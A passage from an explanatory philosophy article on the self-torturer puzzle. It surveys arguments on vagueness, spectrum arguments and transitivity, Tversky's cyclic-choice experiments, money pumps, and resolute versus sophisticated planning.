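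Elson recognises that an unclear result is not always preferable. He would take an option definitely worth 80 units over one worth either 100 or 10, with nothing to settle which. He doubts that this kind of exception applies to the self-torturer, but the example with payments worth 3 to 8 units suggests that it could matter when the zone is wide. A self-torturer who stops at 10 falls short of the best setting by at most 2.5 units, whichever valuation one uses. If he stops at 8, he could fall short by almost 11 units, and at 12 by about 9. No setting in the zone is definitely better than the others, but a cautious person would still have a reason to avoid its edges.

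Elson's answer explains why the self-torturer should take some of the money, why he should not go to the highest setting, and why no exact stopping point seems right. The self-torturer still has to work out roughly where the zone lies, and Budolfson doubts anyone could do that before living with the pain and the money.

### One more step from the peak

Budolfson describes a case with only one choice that is awkward for the idea of a best setting. A kind technician starts the self-torturer at the best setting, with all the money and pain that go with it, and offers him another $10,000 to go up one more step. No further offers will follow. He is certain of all this, including that he is at the best setting. Under standard choice theory, he must refuse unless the next setting is tied for best. Yet accepting can seem perfectly rational, since the added pain looks insignificant and the $10,000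 does not.

Tenenbaum and Raffman make a similar point with their example of Barry, who is offered a single injection. They think he may accept it, although under standard choice theory anyone who should refuse a step in the series should also refuse the same step on its own. They allow that someone could rationally have preferences that favour refusing a single offer, but deny that the self-torturer's ordinary preferences are like that.

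Budolfson's case is the cleaner test. Barry has the pain of the stopping point, but Tenenbaum and Raffman do not say that he also has the fortune the self-torturer would have made by then. If money is worth less to people the more they have, the same payment may be worth the pain to Barry but not to a self-torturer who already has millions. A defender of standard choice theory could then agree that Barry should accept without agreeing that the self-torturer should. That reply is not available in Budolfson's technician case, because there the self-torturer has the money as well as the pain.

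Vagueness helps a little more if a person starts in the borderline zone. One more step is then not definitely a mistake, so a defender who follows Elson can let him take it or refuse. But Non-Segmentation is supposed to permit a single step from any setting, including those far above the zone, where the defender must still require him to refuse.

The defender can also question the intuition. At the peak, the next step of pain harms the self-torturer about as much as the payment benefits him. In the stretched version of Elson's model, where the peak is at 300, the harm was 0.1675 and the benefit 0.1667. Someone who pictures a trivial twinge against a large sum is probably imagining a lower setting, where the trade is a good one. At the peak, he is required to refuse, but accepting would be only a tiny mistake. That makes the verdict easier to believe, although it won't persuade anyone who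 thinks unfelt pain should count for nothing.

Budolfson considers a principle he calls Dominance of Significant Effects to explain why accepting might be rational even there. The principle is that it is rational to prefer one option to another if it is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any other. The payment is a significant gain and the extra pain is not a significant loss, so the self-torturer may take the step.

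Many critics reject this principle because it supports each step on the dial, even though a thousand of them lead to agony. Its results also depend on how one divides up the series. It supports each of ten steps taken separately, but not all ten taken together if they significantly increase the pain.

A commenter on Chappell's 2011 post proposed a similar principle, that a noticeable gain in wealth outweighs an unnoticeable increase in pain. Chappell replied that this principle must fail at some step, since setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, and that a noticeable gain can still be fairly unimportant. For a self-torturer who already has $9.99 million, another $10,000 adds only about 0.1% to his winnings.

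Chappell's *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) applies the averaging argument to a single step. If a hundred steps together leave someone worse off, and no step is a better trade than the one before it, the hundredth step cannot be worth taking. Chappell thinks accepting it would be incoherent, even as a one-off choice.

Chappell also rejects the suggestion that small increases in pain do not matter as long as one's life remains "relatively pain-free". He writes that "pain is pain", whatever people call it. Suppose this description clearly applies up to 19 units of pain and clearly fails from 25. Someone who cared only about the description might rather go from 0 to 19 than from 19 to 25, although the first change adds more than three times as much pain.

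A philosopher who thinks that rational preferences can be circular might reject the averaging argument, keep the principle and accept that it justifies every step. Budolfson notes that this might not trouble such a philosopher, provided some other principle of rationality requires the self-torturer to stop in time.

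## Can rational preferences run in a circle?

Quinn thought that the self-torturer's preferences could be both cyclic and rational. The American philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin raised the more radical possibility that "better than" is not transitive. If one outcome can be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first, then a person with cyclic preferences may be ranking the options correctly.

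### From a year of agony to an eternity of mild pain

Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes Rachels's best-known example, in which one person could have any of 26 experiences:

- A: 1 year of excruciating agony
- B: 100 years of slightly less intense pain
- C: 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than in B
- and so on, down to Z: 10^50 years of mild pain

B seems worse than A, because its pain is only slightly milder but lasts a hundred times as long. C seems worse than B for the same reason, and so on down to Z. If "worse than" is transitive, Z is worse than A. Yet many people think Z is better, since no amount of mild pain seems as bad as a year of agony. Temkin's version starts with two years of torture and ends with a hangnail that hurts for thousands of years.

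Arguments like these are called spectrum arguments. They link two very different options by a chain of small steps, each apparently an improvement (here, going from Z up to A). Carlson finds three claims behind the examples:

1. Any pain is less bad than one that is only a little milder but lasts much longer.
2. A series of small steps leads from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
3. Very mild discomfort, however long it lasts, is preferable to extreme pain that lasts for a significant time.

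Together with transitivity, these claims lead to a contradiction, so at least one of the four must be false. Temkin does not insist on rejecting transitivity. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, quotes him as "loath to deny" transitivity and equally loath to give up the views that conflict with it.

"Better than" could fail to be transitive if the value of an outcome depends on what one compares it with. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, contrasts two views. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, so outcomes can be ranked much as people can be ranked by height. On the Essentially Comparative View, different considerations can matter in different comparisons. Which of Y and Z is better might then depend on duration, because they hurt about equally, while which of A and Z is better depends on intensity.

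Quinn's claim is more modest because it concerns what one person wants. The self-torturer can prefer 301 to 300 without 301 being better for him, and Chappell thinks his preferences are mistaken in this way. Rachels and Temkin describe judgments about value that most people share, so a critic has to say which of those judgments is false. Their steps are also noticeable, unlike Quinn's. Pummer stipulates that each drop in intensity is just perceptible, which avoids the dispute about unfelt pain.

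### Does the chain ever reach the hangnail?

Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* compares the argument to the ancient puzzle of Achilles and the tortoise. Whenever Achilles reaches the place where the tortoise was, the tortoise has moved on, so he seems never to catch it. A series of ever smaller drops in pain might likewise never reach mild pain.

Suppose agony has an intensity of 100, a hangnail has an intensity of 1, and each step closes 1% of the remaining gap. The intensity falls to 99.01, then 98.03, and so on, without ever reaching 1. Every pain in the series could be worse than the one before it, and a hangnail could still be better than all of them.

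Carlson accepts that the argument has this gap but considers it a technicality. If every drop is the same size, say 1 unit, the chain reaches the hangnail in 99 steps, and the claim that a much longer duration makes up for each drop remains just as plausible. People can also probably tell only a finite number of intensities apart, which rules out an endless series of distinguishable pains. These replies seem sufficient, so anyone who wants to keep transitivity has to reject one of the three claims.

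### A formula that breaks the chain

One could reject the first claim by supposing that extra time matters less and less. For example, let the badness of a pain be its intensity multiplied by *t*/(1 + *t*), where *t* is its duration in years. The fraction is 2/3 after two years and 0.995 after 200 years, and it never reaches 1. If each pain is 1% milder than the last and goes on for a hundred times as long, the chain begins like this:

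| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 66.7 |
| 99 | 200 | 98.5 |
| 98.01 | 20,000 | 98.0 |

The first link makes things worse, as it seems to. The second is a slight improvement, and would be even if the third pain lasted forever, because that pain's badness can never exceed 98.01. All the later links are improvements too. A hangnail of intensity 1 never reaches a badness of 1, however long it lasts, so it is always better than two years of agony. The ranking is transitive because each pain's badness is a single number.

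Pummer finds it very implausible that duration should matter so little. On the formula, once a pain of intensity 99 has lasted a million years, all further time can add only about 0.0001 to its badness. He illustrates the problem with a coin toss. In one deal, heads means you die at once, and tails means you suffer for a very long time and then die. In the other, you eat a candy bar before dying if the coin lands heads, but the suffering after tails lasts much longer. Pummer thinks that some extension of the pain would outweigh the candy bar. On the formula, no extension can outweigh it if the pain already lasts a million years and the candy bar is worth more than 0.0001.

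A sharper break is also possible, where some slight difference in intensity outweighs any difference in duration. Pummer calls this "a seemingly implausible fanaticism". But if one keeps transitivity and the other two claims, the first claim must fail at some link, whatever formula one uses.

### Could enough mild pain be worse than torture?

The remaining possibility is to reject the third claim. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) does so in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, for a version in which the number of victims grows instead of the duration. One person boiled in water at 200 degrees suffers terribly. It would be worse for 100 people to be boiled at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees. The chain ends with an enormous number of people in mildly uncomfortable water, which by transitivity is worse than the single boiling.

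Bentham's Bulldog doubts that intuitions to the contrary are reliable, because people are bad at imagining large numbers. They will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe seems better than an unimaginably small chance of sparing one person torture. If the same choice arises in enough galaxies, taking the option that seems better every time means preventing a vast number of stubbed toes instead of about one torture.

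A commenter on the post replied that pain may come in distinct tiers. One gamma ray can knock an electron loose, but a trillion radio waves cannot, and torture and a speck of dust activate different nerve fibres and brain circuits. Thresholds like these make a sharp break less strange. But the boundary would still have to fall between two pains that a person could barely tell apart. A change in how nerves respond also does not by itself show that one pain above the boundary is worse than any number below it.

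### Giving up transitivity does not rescue the third claim

Pummer argues that the third claim is hard to defend even without transitivity. He compares every pain in the chain with the same two years of torture. Three years of torture are worse than two. If a longer duration can outweigh a slight drop in intensity, some much longer period of slightly milder pain should be worse than the two years as well. The same reasoning applies to each further drop, until some period with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

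This argument assumes that if extra duration makes up for a small drop when we compare two neighbours, it also does when we compare each of them with the torture. Pummer regards this as treating like cases alike. Someone who accepts the Essentially Comparative View could deny the assumption, since on that view different things may matter in different comparisons. Pummer replies that it is still plausible in its own right. He concludes that the spectrum argument gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, but he leaves open which of the three claims is false.

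Giving up transitivity also creates problems. Bentham's Bulldog supposes that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The pair A and B then seems better than the pair B and C, because A is better than B and B is better than C. But if we instead match B with B and C with A, the second pair seems better, because the Bs are equal and C is better than A. Each pair would then be better than the other, unless a collection can have better parts without being better.

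### Vague and incomparable links

Perhaps not every link is definitely a change for the worse. Two neighbouring pains might be incomparable, meaning that neither is worse but they are not equally bad, or it might be vague which is worse. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, conclude that both ideas can block the argument, but only if the incomparability or vagueness is radical, which has drawbacks. Pummer's discussion suggests one drawback, which is that somewhere in the chain the milder pain would have to remain incomparable with its neighbour no matter how much longer it lasted. He finds this only slightly more plausible than the sharp break.

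Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, raises a different problem by adding pleasure to the chain. The first life contains a year of agony and three years of ecstasy, which balance out so that the life is neither good nor bad overall. Each later life contains the same three years of ecstasy, but its pain is slightly milder and lasts twice as long as in the life before. The last contains about 34 million years of mild pain.

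Suppose that each life is worse than the one before it, and that the first is worse than the last, as the spectrum argument implies. The fourth life, with eight years of severe pain, is surely bad. Nebel assumes that anything worse than something bad is also bad, so every life after the fourth is bad too. The first life is worse than the last, so it must also be bad, but it was chosen to be neutral. Anyone who accepts the circle must either reject Nebel's assumption or deny that any life in the circle is good or bad.

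Nebel argues that calling some of the links incomparable in value does not help. If one life is bad and another is not, the second is better. A life that is neither better nor worse than a bad one must therefore also be bad, so badness still spreads along the chain.

The same reasoning applies to the self-torturer's dial. Setting 1,000 is bad. If each setting is worse than the one above it, then 999 is also bad, and so is every setting down to 0, where he has no pain. So if Nebel is right, not every setting can be better than the one below it, although the self-torturer may still prefer each one to the one below.

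Nebel tentatively blames vagueness. The belief that each bad life in the chain is followed by another bad one resembles the belief that taking a grain from a heap always leaves a heap. People find it hard to accept that a slight difference in intensity could settle whether a life is bad when the difference in duration is so large, but many slight differences in intensity add up to a large one.

### Can "acceptable" be transitive?

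Only a relation between things can be transitive, and "acceptable" is not a relation. "Setting 300 is acceptable" describes a single setting, just as "this life is bad" describes a single life. So even if every step the self-torturer takes is acceptable and the result is not, this isn't a case of "acceptable" failing to be transitive.

As in the heap paradox, the argument fails because it relies on a false tolerance principle, that if setting *n* is acceptable, so is *n* + 1. This failure does not show whether preferences are transitive.

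The relation "is an acceptable exchange for" can easily fail to be transitive. Suppose a person will accept any exchange that leaves her worse off by less than 1 unit of value. After ten exchanges, each at a loss of 0.9 units, she is 9 units worse off, although she would have refused to lose 9 units at once. Standard choice theory can still describe her values. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) make a similar point about "almost better", which is not transitive even though "better" is. They suggest that in some spectrum arguments, certain steps are only almost improvements.

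Someone who accepts a series of small losses has been too lenient about each one, but doesn't necessarily have cyclic preferences. The self-torturer's case is harder because he prefers each new setting to the last.

### Do people choose in circles?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cyclic choices in the laboratory. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
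|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 (29%) | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 (33%) | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 (38%) | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 (42%) | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 (46%) | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's prize as a printed number and its chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, so the chances in neighbouring gambles looked much alike. Tversky screened 18 students and selected eight who seemed inclined to choose in circles. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Some tended to pick the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours but the better chance when they were far apart. They preferred a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a.

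Tversky proposed that they were following a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. A person using this rule first compares the more important feature, here the chance of winning, and considers the prize only if the difference in chances is too small to matter. Researchers now also use such sequences to test AI systems. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* tested language models on five sets of gambles to see whether their choices followed the same pattern.

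Later researchers disputed Tversky's conclusion, partly because people do not always make the same choice when they see the same pair again. Suppose someone's mood varies, and she ranks three options in the order A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Two-thirds of the time she picks A over B, and she picks B over C and C over A equally often. Her choices seem to form a circle, but on any one day her preferences are transitive.

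Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, report that Tversky's result remained controversial because of his statistical analysis. They tested his prediction again and found that few participants chose as his rule predicts. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) challenged a brain-imaging study of people with supposedly intransitive preferences because its measure of intransitivity was not based on any model of how people choose.

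These results weaken the claim that ordinary people have cyclic preferences, but they do not settle whether such preferences would be irrational. We also cannot infer from Tversky's eight students how common cyclic choices are, because of how he selected them.

### Comparing pain with pain and money with money

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, use Tversky's work to explain why each step on the dial is tempting. People often simplify a choice in three stages:

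1. If one option is better in every respect, they choose it.
2. If the options are similar in one respect but not in the other, they ignore the similar one and decide by the other.
3. If neither stage settles the matter, they use some other rule.

For example, an employer scores three job applicants on intelligence and experience. Xavier scores 2 and 6, Yolanda 3 and 4, and Zoe 4 and 2. The employer treats a difference of 1 as negligible, compares intelligence first, turns to experience if intelligence is similar, and goes back to intelligence if experience does not decide. Xavier and Yolanda are similar in intelligence, so Xavier wins on experience. Yolanda beats Zoe in the same way. But Zoe beats Xavier because she scores 2 points higher on intelligence.

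The self-torturer may be doing the same thing. The pain at settings 300 and 301 is similar and the money isn't, so he decides by the money, without asking whether the extra pain is worth $10,000. When he compares 0 with 1,000, the pain is no longer similar, so he decides by the pain. Rachels's chain fits the pattern too, with intensity as the feature people ignore when comparing neighbours.

Voorhoeve and Binmore do not think this way of choosing is always foolish, since it saves effort and seldom causes trouble outside situations that exploit its weakness. When Tversky told participants that their choices were intransitive, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

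To correct the mistake, the self-torturer could compare each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour. He might need at least $60,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to setting 11, but pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749, so setting 11 is better for him than 749. Doing this for every setting gives each one a dollar value, so the resulting order must be transitive. He could check the order by comparing the settings with 1,000 instead, and he would need a distant comparison point to judge the settings near 0.

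This method gives him a reason to distrust his original preferences, because he left the pain out of each comparison between neighbouring settings. Like Elson's answer, it probably does not identify an exact stopping point. A supporter of Quinn could also insist that the self-torturer did consider the extra pain and found it worth the money. And if the later studies are right that people rarely choose in circles, Tversky's results support this explanation less than Voorhoeve and Binmore supposed.

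### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that someone could exploit them for profit. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who has three possible contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first offers a grander title for only slightly less pay. But he prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. He has been offered A. He pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C, then another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He is back with contract A and $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same swaps again.

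The self-torturer is safe from this scheme only because his dial cannot be turned back. If a technician offered to reset it, he would give up his $10 million at setting 1,000 and pay a little extra to return to 0, where he would be willing to start again.

A common reply is that a person who sees the scheme coming can avoid it. Suppose the academic knows that the dean will make up to three offers and stop as soon as he refuses one. Working backwards, he sees that if he accepts the second offer and gets B, he will then pay to get A back and end up $60 poorer with the contract he started with. He would rather keep C and be only $20 poorer, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. He has paid for a contract he prefers to his original one, which is no sign of irrationality.

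Gustafsson answers with a scheme that works even if the academic knows everything in advance. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the meeting:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The academic knows that he would accept the third offer, because he prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get him C, and since he prefers B to C, he would accept the second offer and get B. Refusing the first offer would therefore get him B. Because he foresees this and prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, he accepts the first offer and pays the $20, though he could have kept both A and his money by refusing all three.

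This scheme also avoids a weakness in some earlier ones, which assumed that people would still trust their own rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) had set out to remove that assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In the dean's new scheme, the academic pays at the first offer, so the argument does not depend on how he would reason after a mistake. Gustafsson extends the argument to circles of any length, which would include the self-torturer's 1,001 settings.

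Pummer accepts transitivity but believes that arguments from guaranteed losses fail to establish it. Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. A defender of cyclic preferences, such as the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, could reply that they are harmless as long as a person does not follow them to a bad outcome. The money pump also concerns what people prefer, so using it to show that "better than" is transitive would require the further premise that a rational person could always prefer the better option.

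Gustafsson also assumes that at each offer the academic should consider only what he can still get, whatever he decided earlier. If the academic could resolve at the start to refuse all three offers, and keep to that decision, he would leave with contract A and his $20. Gustafsson rejects this solution, but it is close to what Quinn thought the self-torturer should do.

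## Can a plan made at the start decide where to stop?

The self-torturer could decide at setting 0 to stop at 300, like an academic who resolves in advance to refuse all the dean's offers. When he reaches 300 he will prefer 301, so he needs a reason to keep to his decision.

### Three ways to choose through a series

A series of choices can serve a person badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a dynamic choice problem. People can approach such a problem in at least three ways.

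The simplest approach is to judge each step on its merits. Every week the self-torturer compares his present setting with the next, prefers the next, and advances, until he reaches setting 1,000.

Or he could reason back from the last choice to the one in front of him, as Gustafsson's academic did with the dean's offers. Philosophers call someone who does this a sophisticated chooser. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that such a person adjusts her plans to include only what she will still prefer to do when the time comes.

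He could also make a plan and keep to it even when he later prefers to depart from it, which is called resolute choice. The American philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The philosopher David Gauthier, who defended a similar view, called the book "groundbreaking" in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994).

Sophisticated and resolute choosers agree that nobody should plan to do something they expect not to do. They disagree about what makes an action rational when the time comes to act. The sophisticated chooser thinks it depends on how she ranks her options at that moment, while the resolute chooser thinks a good earlier plan can override that ranking.

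Resolute choice also differs from making it impossible to depart from the plan. Someone who has given away all the biscuits in the house needs no resolve to keep to a diet. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) covers both, and how unrestrained choices can add up to something the chooser did not want. Quinn's self-torturer has only resolve to rely on, because the terms of the offer do not let him lock the dial.

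### Reasoning back from the last setting

An example with exact preferences shows how reasoning back works. Suppose that when two settings are less than 100 apart, the chooser prefers the higher one for the money. When they are 100 or more apart, he prefers the lower one because of the pain. These preferences are cyclic. He prefers 60 to 0 and 120 to 60, but he also prefers 0 to 120. Suppose too that he can't change his mind after refusing a step, and that the last setting is 1,000. He reasons as follows:

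1. At 999, he could stop or go on to 1,000, which is only one setting away. He would go on.
2. At 998, he would know that advancing meant ending up at 1,000, two settings away. He would go on. The same is true at every setting down to 901, which is 99 below the top.
3. At 900, advancing would still mean ending up at 1,000, but that is now 100 settings away. He would stop.
4. From any setting between 801 and 899, he would go on and end up at 900. At 800, he would be 100 settings below 900, so he would stop.
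5. The pattern repeats at 700, 600 and so on, all the way down. At 0, advancing would mean ending up at 100, and he prefers 0 to 100.

He therefore refuses the very first payment, although he likes every setting from 1 to 99 better than the one he is at.

If the dial goes up to 1,050 instead, the stopping points are 950, 850 and so on down to 50. Advancing from 0 now means ending up at 50, so he accepts the first payment and stops with $500,000. Small changes at the top of the dial can make an even bigger difference:

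| Last setting | Where he stops | What he earns |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 99 | $990,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | nothing |
| 1,001 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 1,050 | 50 | $500,000 |

The low settings bring the same pain and the same money in every row. The rows differ only in how many settings the dial has at the agonising end, which he doesn't intend to reach. Yet if we remove setting 1,000, he earns almost a million dollars instead of nothing. The number of settings at that end seems a poor basis for deciding how much pain to accept for how much money. The method also needs a known last step, and the man who passes a doughnut shop every morning doesn't have one.

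Other series of choices have the same effect on people with cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes one in which such a person defeats his own aims by reasoning backward from the last choice.

Portmore shows that looking ahead can even produce contradictory advice. At 0, the self-torturer could advance to 1 and stop there, and he prefers that to staying at 0, so it seems he should advance. But the same argument applies at every setting, and Quinn assumes that the self-torturer always does what he should, so he would go all the way to 1,000. He prefers 0 to 1,000, so it also seems he should not advance.

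The argument for advancing relies on what the self-torturer *could* do after the first step, while the argument against relies on what he *would* do. Portmore rejects both and holds that the self-torturer should compare only the futures he could bring about while responding properly to his reasons. This avoids the contradiction, but we still need to know when advancing is a proper response to those reasons.

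### Quinn's solution

White divides plan-based solutions into two stages. The self-torturer first needs a way to decide where to stop, and then a reason to stop when he gets there.

The first stage is not trivial, because the self-torturer has no favourite setting to plan for. Quinn proposed comparing only settings that are some distance apart. In White's example, the self-torturer considers 0, 50, 100, 150 and so on. He prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list, but definitely likes 350 less than one of them. He should then plan to stop at 300.

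Carlson developed this into a rule, which White describes. If the self-torturer has a definite preference between every two settings, he should plan to stop at the highest one that he prefers to every lower one. If some of his preferences are unclear, he should leave just enough settings out of the series for a definite change of preference to appear.

The chooser in the worked example does much better with Carlson's rule than by reasoning back. He prefers 99 to every lower setting, but for each setting from 100 up, he prefers the one 100 below it, so he should plan to stop at 99. The answer is the same whether the dial ends at 1,000 or 1,050.

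The second stage is more controversial. When the self-torturer reaches 300, he still prefers 301. Quinn answers, in a passage White quotes, that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including facts about preferences. The self-torturer knew from the start that he would have this preference, so he has learned nothing new and has no grounds for changing the plan. He would have grounds if the pain turned out to be milder than in the trials, or if the payment suddenly rose to $1 million.

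A plan is appealing because the self-torturer's reasons to advance are the same every week and, as White points out, a plan adds a consideration that applies at only one setting. If he planned to stop at 300, that is the only setting at which he can say he meant to stop there.

Quinn's solution also allows one-off choices. Barry, the man with the bad back, has no plan about injections, so accepting a single injection would not violate any plan.

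A common worry about resolute choice is that it gives a person too little say when the time comes to act. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare the resolute chooser to a machine locked into its plan. Quinn's rule is a little more flexible, because it lets the person reconsider when new information arrives. But in his story none arrives, so in practice the self-torturer is locked in from the first week.

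### Andreou's objection

It also isn't obvious why the self-torturer needs a plan to overrule his preferences. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, examines the usual answer, which is that a series of rational choices would otherwise lead him, foreseeably, to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with. Set out in premises, the argument for a binding plan is:

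1. Taken on its own, each step up the dial is a rational choice, because he prefers the next setting.
2. He can foresee that taking every step will lead him to 1,000.
3. He prefers 0, where he started, to 1,000.
4. A rational person does not knowingly let a series of choices lead to something he likes less than what he started with.
5. Therefore he must at some point refuse a step that he would prefer to take, and a reasonable plan can tell him which one.

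Andreou thinks this is a very misleading way to present the puzzle. An example shows what is wrong with the fourth premise. Suppose a woman has cyclic preferences among five cups of tea, A to E, all of them good. Each is made from slightly better leaves than the one before but is slightly cooler. She doesn't mind the small difference in warmth between neighbouring cups, so she prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and E to D. But the difference in warmth between A and E is large enough to bother her, so she prefers A to E.

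She starts with A and swaps it for B, then C, D and E. She ends up with a cup she likes less than A, and she could have seen this coming. Yet she doesn't seem to have made a serious mistake. Whichever cup she kept, she would have preferred another. If she had kept A, for example, she would have preferred B.

Whichever cup she started with, she could have ended up with one she liked less. If she had started with C, she could have swapped it for D, E, A and then B, and she likes B less than C. Someone with cyclic preferences can always end up with something they like less than what they started with if they make enough swaps.

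The self-torturer's preferences have the same structure as hers, but going to setting 1,000 is plainly a disaster and drinking cup E is not. So the structure alone can't explain what is wrong with going to 1,000. It must also matter that setting 1,000 is agony, not just that he prefers setting 0 to it.

This objection weakens the argument more than the plan. Quinn could replace the fourth premise with a narrower one, that a rational person does not knowingly end up in agony when he could have stopped with a fortune and bearable pain. The self-torturer would still need to stop somewhere, and he could still use a plan to decide where. But his reason to stop would then be how bad the later settings are, and it is less clear why he should have to stop exactly where he planned.

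### Would he regret dropping the plan?

The American philosopher Michael Bratman gives a different reason to keep a plan, which is that one would later regret dropping it. Alberts describes two cases that Bratman uses to test rules about plans.

In one of them, Ann likes to drink beer with dinner and read a book afterwards, but she can't concentrate on the book after more than one beer. Before dinner, she would rather have one beer and the book. Once she has drunk the first beer, she would rather have a second than read. She knows this change of mind is temporary and that after dinner she will wish she had stopped at one. A sophisticated chooser couldn't even plan to have only one beer, because she would expect to want the second after the first. A resolute chooser would make the plan and keep to it, which seems right.

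The other case seems to count against resolute choice. A billionaire will pay you a large sum on Tuesday if, on Monday, you intend to drink a disgusting but nonlethal toxin on Wednesday. By Wednesday, drinking the toxin can't affect whether you get the money. A resolute chooser would drink it anyway. Quinn's rule seems to have the same result, since the plan was worth making on Monday and nothing unexpected has happened since.

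Bratman thinks that this takes loyalty to plans too far. He proposes that a person should keep to a plan that she now prefers to drop if two things are true:

- If she keeps to it, she will later be glad that she did.
- If she drops it, she will later wish that she had not.

Ann passes both tests, so she should refuse the second beer. Someone who pours the toxin away on Wednesday will not regret it, so the rule does not require anyone to drink it.

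Alberts objects that a person who knows all this on Monday can't intend to drink the toxin, because nobody can intend to do what they believe they won't do. That person would therefore never get the money. The same condition applies to the self-torturer. He can plan to stop at 300 only if he believes he will stop there, so he needs to see in advance why he would refuse a payment he will want to accept.

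Regret could be the reason, but the self-torturer's case differs from Ann's. Her preference for a second beer lasts for part of an evening, and then she goes back to her old view. He prefers 301 to 300 before he starts, when he gets to 300, and for the rest of his life. If he goes one step past his plan and stops, he won't later change his mind and regret it.

Bratman therefore needs to show that the self-torturer wouldn't stop after one more step. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss his argument using the example of a plan to stop at 25. Bratman thinks the self-torturer may reasonably expect that, if he drops the plan when he reaches 25, he will follow the "slippery slope" all the way to 1,000. The plan was his best chance of playing the game without going to the end, and if he doesn't keep to it, there is little reason to think he would keep to a later one. He would certainly regret ending up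 at 1,000, so he should stop at 25.

### Planning for 25 and stopping at 26

Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that the self-torturer should keep to the plan if his only options are to stop at setting 25 or go on to 1,000. But they see no reason for him to think so. Some settings above 25 are acceptable, and the last is plainly unacceptable. If he is rational, he has good reason to expect that he will stop somewhere in between.

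Some people may be unable to stop anywhere except at a point they chose in advance. Bratman's advice is sound for them. A dieter who knows that the second biscuit always leads to the tenth has a good reason not to eat the second. But this is true of particular people, not of rational people in general. Portmore notes that Quinn rejects another solution because it "cannot work" for someone who assumes that he will always act rationally. Bratman's prediction seems to have the same weakness, since it requires the self-torturer to expect to behave foolishly later.

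The prediction also depends on taking a single departure from the plan as evidence of what he will do next. Going from 25 to 26 is at most a sign that he is the sort of person who will go on to 27. It doesn't force him to. Some decision theorists think that only an action's effects should count, not what it reveals about the person. Bratman believes that even they should accept this inference, and Tenenbaum and Raffman grant him this for the sake of argument.

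Tenenbaum and Raffman then ask what is wrong with a self-torturer who plans to stop at 25, changes his mind when he gets there, and stops at 26. With Quinn's payments, he has $260,000 instead of $250,000. He can't feel the difference in pain, and he prefers 26 to both 25 and 0. Solutions based on plans seem to imply that he has acted irrationally, and they can't see why. It wouldn't be fair to say that he was just lucky to stop at 26, because he was in full control of the dial.

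The same question arises if he chooses the stopping point by chance. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests using a coin or a random number generator to pick a setting within a safe range. Suppose the generator picks 212 and the self-torturer stops at 213. If 213 is also acceptable, it is hard to say what he did wrong.

A defender of plans might answer that any reason to stop at 26 was already a reason to stop at 25. If it wasn't good enough at 25, it won't be good enough at 26 or anywhere else, so someone who goes past the planned stopping point has no reason left to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that this argument assumes a series of choices can be irrational only if at least one of those choices is irrational, and they reject that assumption.

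White thinks the case of 25 and 26 raises a good question that defenders of plan-based solutions have to answer, but does not refute those solutions. It is hard to see what harm one extra step does. But if the self-torturer may revise his plan whenever the next setting is acceptable and he prefers it, he may also revise it at 26 and at 27, and the plan would not determine where he stops. Defenders have to say either that even the first harmless revision is a mistake, or that he may make some revisions but not too many. The second answer requires a way to say how many are too many, which is much like the problem the plan was meant to solve.

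### The self-torturer who never made a plan

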